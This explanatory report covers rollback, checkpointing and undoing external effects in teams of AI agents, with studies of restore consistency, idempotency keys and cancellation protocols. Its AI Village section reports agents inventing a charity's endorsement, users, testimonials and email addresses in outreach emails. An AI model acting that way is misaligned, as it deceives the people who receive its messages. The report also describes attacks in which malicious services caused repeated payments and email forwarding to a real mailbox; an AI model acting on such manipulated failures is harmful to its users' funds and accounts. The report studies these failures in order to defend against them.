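Hermes restores the chosen files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both, so its figure probably depends on which option the test used. E2B avoids both kinds of inconsistency by saving everything in the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) at the same moment. For a team of agents working in one sandbox, that would serve as a joint checkpoint.

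Wu and colleagues re-ran the steps after the checkpoint three times under unchanged conditions and found a difference that mattered in 67.7% of all runs. They counted a difference if a language model had judged beforehand that it could make the task fail or change its outcome. They checked every case by hand and agreed with nearly all of the system's findings. If one different result in three re-runs was enough to count, a single re-run differed at least 31% of the time on average. If R, P and B each redid their work once with a 31% chance of a difference, at least one of them would produce something different about two times in three.

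A different result is not necessarily worse, since R is supposed to read the quotation differently the second time. The danger is that a broad rollback also undoes sound work.

Wu and colleagues traced many of the differences to checkpoints that did not specify the next step, the conditions for a correct result or the relevant details of the environment. The restored agent then fills in the missing information in its own way. They also found 1,357 phrases in the checkpoints whose meaning depends on outside conditions, such as "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). If R's checkpoint says "use the current exchange rate", R will convert the price at whatever rate applies after the rollback. Wu and colleagues recommend saving exact values, such as the rate itself and its date.

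The audit measures how well five products restore one agent at a time, and none of its runs involved a team whose members had to be restored to matching states. It therefore bears on cooperating agents only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close, since an agent's conversation and files can contradict each other in the same way as two agents' checkpoints. Contradictions may well be more common in teams, which have more parts that can become inconsistent. Wu and colleagues caution against ranking the five products because the products save checkpoints at different times, and for E2B the researchers chose the times themselves.

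### Returning with a memory of the failure

*AgentRewind* tests what happens when a system restores an agent's context and files to the same moment. The agent has two extra tools, one to list checkpoints and one to return to a checkpoint it chooses. Before going back, the agent writes a note about what it tried and what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the conversation, adds this note and all earlier ones to the conversation, and lets the agent continue.

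One test task was to repair a software library and then list its image files, including six deliberately damaged ones. The agent repaired the library but ran the listing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It could not recreate their exact contents without rewinding. An agent that restarted from the beginning after every failure got the files back but had to repeat the repairs, and none of its 26 attempts met every requirement. The agent that could rewind returned to the moment before it ran the listing program. It kept its repairs, read in its note that the setting had destroyed the files, and finished the task with the correct setting.

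The main test ran each method three times on 82 long engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4. Agents that could rewind completed 87.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.0% for agents that restarted with a record of their failures and 62.2% for agents that carried on. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 51.2%, 43.1% and 33.7%, and the lead over restarting was no longer statistically significant. In a separate test, the researchers continued each of 50 stuck runs with and without the rewind tools. Agents completed 15 of the runs with the tools and four without them.

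The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version, with GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% | 63.5% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% | 81.4% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was considerably worse than not rewinding at all. The agent then works from an earlier point in the conversation, but the files still contain the later changes. This fits the contradictions Wu and colleagues found, and suggests that a team should not roll back P's conversation if it can't also restore the shared files P changed.

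Rewinding without a note was also worse than carrying on. The model ran at its lowest randomness setting in these tests, so a restored agent that sees the same conversation will probably make the same choice again. It needs new information to do better, and so would R after returning to minute 10 and seeing the same quotation.

After each failed submission in these tasks, the test environment named the first requirement that the work did not meet, so the agents knew that something was wrong and had an accurate clue about what it was. R's team had no such help. When the workspace was itself a Git repository, which keeps a history of changes to files, *AgentRewind* restored the files but left the later history in place. Only two of the 82 tasks used such a workspace.

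Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *COCO*, tried an earlier version of the idea with several agents. A monitor checks the output of selected agents while the rest of the workflow continues. If it finds an error, the system returns to the agent that made it, adds the faulty output and a diagnosis to that agent's instructions, and restarts the workflow from there. The later steps of the original run are then wasted. On four sets of questions and short writing or programming tasks, the average score rose from 0.699 to 0.744 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

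Part of the gain may come from the monitor rather than the rollback. With Llama 3.1 as the working model, a Qwen3 monitor raised the average score by 9.5%, but a Llama monitor raised it by only 0.6%. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of models, but Qwen3 was also the stronger model.

### Can the note bring the error back?

The note an agent carries back through a rollback is an orphan message by the usual definition, because the restored agent receives it but the rollback has erased the later state that sent it. The designers keep the note because the restored agent does worse without it. But the agent writes the note while the error is still in its conversation, so the note may contain the error.

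Suppose the supplier disputes B's payment and the team rolls back P without knowing about R's misreading. P might write, "This supplier is the cheapest but disputes payments, so agree the amount before ordering." The dispute is real, but the claim that the supplier is the cheapest comes from the wrong price. P would start again with the conclusion that the rollback was meant to remove, and it would now look like something P had learned from experience.

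Models often accept their own earlier claims. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes tests in which four models saw their own earlier answer to a question, with no new evidence. Of the answers they then gave, 84.2% repeated the earlier answer when it was hedged, and 95.2% did when it was stated confidently. The tests involved answering questions rather than resuming a task, but a restored agent that reads its own old conclusion is in a similar position.

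Liang and colleagues' results weakly support the same conclusion. When they added the monitor's feedback without step-by-step reasoning, the average score fell from 0.690 to 0.683, a drop small enough to be chance. They attribute the drop to the old faulty output in the extended context, which can confuse a model that does not reason about it. When they added step-by-step reasoning as well, the score rose to 0.722.

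The gains from notes in *AgentRewind* do not settle whether agents withdraw and redo work correctly after a rollback, because the agents had learned from the test environment which requirement they had failed. A fairer test for R's team would be to plant a false conclusion in the note and count how often the restored agent acted on it.

*DeepRewind* (2026) suggests one remedy, a system for research agents that holds back a conclusion until the evidence supports it and rolls back conclusions the agent accepted too early. The researchers gave GPT-4o misleading claims at the start of a task and measured how often it avoided adopting them before it found independent support. The system raised that share by 29.5 points on average. The finished reports improved less, with average gains of 3.6 points in recall (the share of expected findings the report contained) and 3.1 points in precision (the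 share of its findings that were sound).

An agent could write its notes with the same caution, recording what it did and what happened, and marking every conclusion as unconfirmed until it has checked it again. P's note would read, "The supplier disputed the payment. Whether the supplier is the cheapest is unconfirmed." Alternatively, someone who already knows the cause could write the note. For R, they would write that the earlier reading of the quotation was wrong and that R should read it again.

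### Checking a restore before it takes effect

An agent that redoes its work perfectly can still do harm if it repeats an action whose effects remain. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that checks for this before a restore. The program also covers forks, where a run splits into alternatives, and merges, where the alternatives rejoin.

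In one example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, obtains the school's approval, and authorises a payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to look at a second supplier. The restored conversation doesn't include the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay the second supplier as well.

The checker works in four steps, using a record that the agent cannot change. The record contains the task's structure, the results the task must still be able to reach, which calls refer to the same action, what the runtime has already authorised, and the rules for calls that overlap with the restore.

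1. The checker works out what the task would look like after the restore, and which results must still be possible.
2. It decides whether each remaining call needs a new authorisation or reuses an old one. A repeated request for the school's approval reuses the first approval.
3. It lists every order in which the calls could complete each result, and removes those that break the rules.
4. It removes any order that would, at some point along the way, leave a still-possible result with no permitted way to finish. Each removal can expose others, so the checker repeats this step until nothing changes.

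If no order is left, the checker blocks the restore and returns a proof that it cannot be done safely. Otherwise, the runtime may allow any of the remaining orders, but no others.

The fourth step matters because two plans can each be safe on their own and still conflict. Zheng and colleagues describe a software release with a normal plan, which requires approval before deployment, and an emergency plan, which deploys first and reports afterward. The rules permit both orders, and the task must keep both plans available. If the agent deploys first, the normal plan can no longer finish, so the checker removes the emergency order. The emergency plan then cannot finish, so the checker removes the normal order too and rejects the combination.

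Zheng and colleagues prove that the checker accepts a restore if and only if there is a safe way to carry it out, and they verified central parts of the theory with Lean, a program for checking proofs. They also show that every exact checker needs all four kinds of information. For example, if the record lists all calls and authorisations but not which belong together, two situations with the same record could require opposite verdicts. Any tool call after the check puts the verdict out of date, so the checker has to run again.

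The guarantee concerns permission and completion, so a payment based on R's misreading could still pass, as with Atomix and Cordon. The checker also does not test whether a restored agent still holds a mistaken belief, because the model does not cover the agent's reasoning.

It also needs a finite description of the task in advance and rejects calls that do not match that description. This suits a purchasing process better than open-ended research, in which agents decide their next step as they go. The number of possible orders can also become a problem, since ten calls that may run in any order can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways.

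After a rollback, the checker must also recognise a repeated action that the agent words differently. Zheng and colleagues' runtime converts each request to a standard form and treats requests with the same form as the same action. If B repeats its payment with the same amount, the runtime would reuse the first authorisation and B would not pay twice. A request with the corrected amount would probably count as a new action, and a rule that allows one payment per order would block it. If the task still required payment at the right price, the checker would reject the restore, and the team would have to add a step, such as a refund, or have whoever set the requirement remove it.

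## What can be done once an action has reached the outside world?

Before the team can pay the right price, it needs the supplier's cooperation to deal with the payment it has already made.

### Where the outside begins

In the classical theory, the outside world meant devices such as printers and cash machines. Among cooperating agents, an outside recipient may be another language model that looks just like a teammate. A recipient is outside if the team cannot return it to its state before the message arrived. Wu and colleagues similarly define the outside world as everything that restoring the agents does not restore, such as remote services, mailboxes and the lasting results of earlier actions.

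| Recipient | Can the team roll it back? | What the team can do later |
|---|---|---|
| P, with a checkpoint from before the message | Yes | Roll P back |
| P, after the team has deleted its older checkpoints | Only by restarting P | Restart P or send it a correction |
| The supplier's agent | No | Ask it to cancel, or send a correction |
| A person at the warehouse | No | Write again |
| A public web page | The page, but not its readers | Edit the page and add a notice |

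The same sentence is therefore internal when R sends it to P and an external effect when R sends it to the supplier's agent. A shared database is internal if the system saves and restores it together with the agents, and external otherwise. Looking something up usually leaves nothing to undo, and Wu and colleagues don't count it as an external effect.

### Cancelling through the agent protocols

A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open standard for communication between agents from different companies. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it standardizes the card that describes an agent and how to reach it, the task, the message, and the artifact that a task produces. One of its stated goals is to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. This protects company secrets but also prevents B from restoring the supplier's agent to a checkpoint.

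Suppose B places its order by sending a message to the supplier's agent, which opens a task. While the task is running, B can ask to cancel it. The supplier's agent will try, but the specification does not guarantee success. Once the task has finished, a cancellation request returns an error, and the task accepts no further messages. B then has to send a correction as a new message, which can refer to the old task. The supplier's agent should use that reference to understand the request, but it doesn't have to reverse anything. None of the specification's eleven operations retracts a delivered message.

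Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes the call only as one that "cancels a task in progress", so developers who read no further may expect too much of it. B may also learn the task's identifier too late to cancel, because by default its request stays open until the task has finished or needs more input. B can ask for an immediate reply instead, which seems sensible for any order it might need to cancel.

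The Model Context Protocol (2026), which connects agents to tools, lets an agent send a notice to cancel a request only if the agent believes the request is still running. The work may finish before the notice arrives. Under the protocol, the tool's server may ignore the notice if the work is complete or cannot be cancelled. Otherwise it should stop the work and send no response, and the agent should ignore any response that still arrives.

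These rules can hide a completed payment. MCP Ruby SDK's *Cancellation*, the documentation of a toolkit for building such servers, explains that the toolkit does not stop a tool by force. A long-running tool has to check whether someone has cancelled the request, and if it finishes after detecting the cancellation, the server suppresses its response. If B cancels a payment just as it goes through, the money may leave while B's log shows only a cancelled call. After cancelling, B should therefore check the bank's records for the payment.

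### Forgotten and repeated effects

Rolling back past an external effect can cause agents to lose track of the effect or repeat it. In the running example, B returns to a point before minute 17, so its conversation no longer contains the payment of minute 18. If B does nothing more, the team has lost track of a payment that still exists, and B no longer has the confirmation number it would need to ask for a refund. If P sends a new instruction, B pays again.

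Forgotten effects and orphaned actions are separate problems. B's payment is orphaned because it was based on a wrong price, and it would still be orphaned if B remembered it. A rollback can also make B forget a correct payment.

One failure can cause both results. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent requests a new password-like credential for a cloud service, intending to record its identifier and then revoke the old credential. The service creates the new credential, but the agent fails before recording the identifier. After the rollback, the agent requests another credential and manages that one from then on. The first new credential stays active, and nobody keeps track of it.

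Wu and colleagues also attacked LangGraph, which saves a checkpoint after each step of a workflow, by making it repeat a payment. A user approved one invoice, and LangGraph saved the approval. The next step sent the payment and then requested a receipt from a service that the attacker controlled. That service returned an error, so the step failed and LangGraph saved no checkpoint of the payment. When the workflow resumed, it reran the whole step and paid again under the same approval. An ordinary outage of the receipt service could also cause a second payment.

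A repeated action can also do something different the second time. In another of their attacks, an agent using Cline set up email forwarding on a test mailbox, then switched to a real mailbox to inspect it. A malicious service caused a failure, and the user restored the task to the point before the forwarding step. The rollback did not affect the mail service, which still had the real mailbox selected. When the agent repeated the forwarding step, it set up forwarding on the real mailbox.

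Wu and colleagues found forgotten or repeatable effects in only 40 (2.3%) of the 1,735 audited runs. They attribute the low rate to the tasks, few of which used outside services, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for agents that pay bills or send mail.

### Why changing the order does not help

Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent could avoid these problems by recording each action at the right moment. They built two versions of each of 96 workflows that ended in a payment, a message or a change to some resource. One version acted and then saved a record of the action, and the other saved the record first. They caused a failure between the two steps and let the system resume from its latest checkpoint. A recovery failed if it repeated an action that had already happened or skipped one that had not.

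| Kind of action | Workflows | Failed when acting first | Failed when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 (94%) | 93 (97%) |

These rates apply only to failures that fall exactly between the two steps, and they don't show how often that happens.

Neither paying first nor recording first can work, because the record looks the same in two situations that need opposite responses. If B pays first and finds no record after a failure, it may have failed before paying, and should pay now, or just after paying, and should not pay again. If B records first and finds a record, it may also have failed before or after paying. Any rule B follows will be wrong in one of the two situations. Adding more records doesn't help, because B can always fail between paying and writing the next record. B needs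 either information from the bank to tell the situations apart or a way to make a repeated payment harmless.

### Idempotency keys and effect records

An idempotency key makes repeating a request harmless. B attaches a unique code to its payment request, and the bank stores the code with the result. If the same code arrives again, the bank returns the stored result without paying again. B can then act first and repeat the request after any failure, because the repeat makes the payment only if the first request didn't.

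B has to send the same key after a rollback. If it generates a random key each time, the restored B will send a new one and pay twice. A safer key is derived from something fixed before the checkpoint, such as an order number, or supplied by the software that runs the agent. The recipient also has to support keys. In A2A, an agent may use a message's identifier to detect duplicates but doesn't have to, so B can't rely on the supplier's agent to ignore a repeated order.

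A durable effect record is a list of outside actions that the system stores separately from everything a rollback restores. It matters even more for late-discovered mistakes than for crashes, because a crash causes trouble only if it comes between the action and the record. Rolling B back after a mistake erases any note B made in its own conversation at minute 18, however promptly B wrote it. B can then lose track of everything it has done outside since its checkpoint.

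In *Agent libOS*, the runtime writes its intended action to such a record, sends the request, and then writes the outcome. After a crash between the two entries, it treats the outcome as unknown. It does not send the request again, and it may not conclude from a missing reply that nothing happened. If the connection to the outside service has a function for checking receipts, the runtime can use it to find out what happened. Otherwise the task may be left for a person to investigate, which takes time but avoids a second payment.

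While an action's outcome is unknown, other agents should not do work that depends on it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that compares what an operation changed with what the application approved beforehand. The result can match, differ or remain undetermined. If the reply to a payment request is lost, the result is undetermined, and EffectMatch blocks both a retry and any work that depends on the payment. In the running example, the logistics agent L would not hire a van until someone had established whether the order existed.

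EffectMatch allows each approval to be used for only one attempt and marks it as used before sending an irreversible request. If a crash follows, a payment may never be made, but the same approval cannot be used to pay twice. On 206 public business tasks, the system accepted every correct run and stopped every incorrect change tested. It can hold some database changes open and cancel them before they become final. Once a payment has been sent, it can only stop the work that follows.

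These remedies prevent duplicates and record what happened, but they do not correct a wrong payment. Suppose the quotation says $460 but R read $400. After the rollback, B tries to pay $460. If its key is based on the order number, the bank recognises the key and either rejects the request or returns the confirmation of the earlier $400 payment, which B may mistake for confirmation of full payment. If the key includes the amount, the bank treats the $460 as a new payment and the supplier receives $860. B should pay the missing $60 under a new key, but it can calculate that amount only if the effect record shows the $400 payment. EffectMatch would have accepted the original payment if the application had calculated the approved amount from R's misread price.

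### Compensating, notifying or accepting the loss

Once the team knows that a wrong action stands, it can compensate for the action, as in a saga. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* includes compensation in its definition of rollback, where compensation is available. The compensation is itself an external effect, so it needs its own key and its own entry in the record. Without them, B may receive two refunds if it crashes after asking for one and then asks again.

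*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the recovery procedure in advance and identifying irreversible actions before a changed agent goes into service, so that stricter controls can apply to them. The paper is about agents that modify themselves, but the advice suits any agent that can spend money.

The team can also notify everyone who may have acted on the mistake. This matters most when the action released information, because the harm comes from what readers do next. The team needs a list of who received what, and the recipients may have passed the information on. A later correction helps fewer people. If 30 people receive a false email and each has a 10% chance per day of acting on it, a correction after one day comes too late for about three people, and a correction after ten days comes too late for about 20.

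Sometimes the supplier refuses a refund, or the refund would cost more to obtain than it is worth. The team then has to accept the loss, but it should still record the payment, the error that caused it and the decision to let the payment stand. Without that record, a restored agent might ask for the refund again, and an agent that uses past orders to choose a supplier might take the payment as a sign that the price was good.

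### A false claim that spread through outreach emails

Public accounts of such chains among real agents are scarce. The most relevant is *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Village's report on its own project, in which models from several companies pursue shared goals with access to email and the web. One such chain arose from the goal of reducing global poverty.

1. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. It and three other Claude models emailed charities to promote it.
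2. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. It replied separately to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and declined both times.
3. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof".
4. The agents repeated the claim in their own emails, and it grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the charity had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 ended up claiming that the charity was "deploying globally", although its own notes recorded the rejection.

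Within two weeks, the four models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and, for a separate project, to games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, more by luck than because of any safeguard, since the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

AI Village does not state how long the false claim circulated before anyone noticed it. The fix was to tell the agents not to send unsolicited email. This stopped further external effects, but the report mentions no correction to the people who had already received false claims.

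It is also unclear how many of the false claims about the charity came from Sonnet 4.5's message. In the emails about the second project, a puzzle game, no agent had passed on a false claim beforehand, but the models still invented users and testimonials, often after five to ten emails. Some false claims about the charity would probably have appeared without the message. Rolling every agent back to before the message would have removed the claim from their conversations, but not their tendency to exaggerate.

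Recipients may not welcome a correction either. Gizmodo reports that a programmer responded furiously to a different unsolicited email from the same project, run by the non-profit Sage, although the email only thanked him for his work on simpler software. People who have received false claims from an agent may prefer a correction from a person.

Evidence from businesses is broader but less informative about chains of agents. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported lost revenue from agent failures. Kore.ai, which sells agent software, commissioned the survey, and the figures don't show how many cases involved one agent acting on another's mistake. A public account of a wrong payment that passed through several agents, with the time of each step, would be much more useful, but none seems to exist.

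### How many systems offer any rollback

Few of the systems researchers have built could have produced such an account. In the June 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues, only 27 of the 435 works (6%) had any rollback mechanism. They include external commitments, such as a half-completed purchase, among the things an agent must answer for, even though these are not part of its memory and often cannot literally be undone.

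The 6% probably understates how common rollback is among working systems, because the 435 works also include benchmarks, studies of failures and older theory, which would not be expected to offer it. But it probably overstates how many works can undo external effects, because it counts any rollback mechanism, and one that restores only an agent's memory does not reverse a payment. Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete census, and newer systems, such as *AgentRewind* from August 2026, have appeared since.
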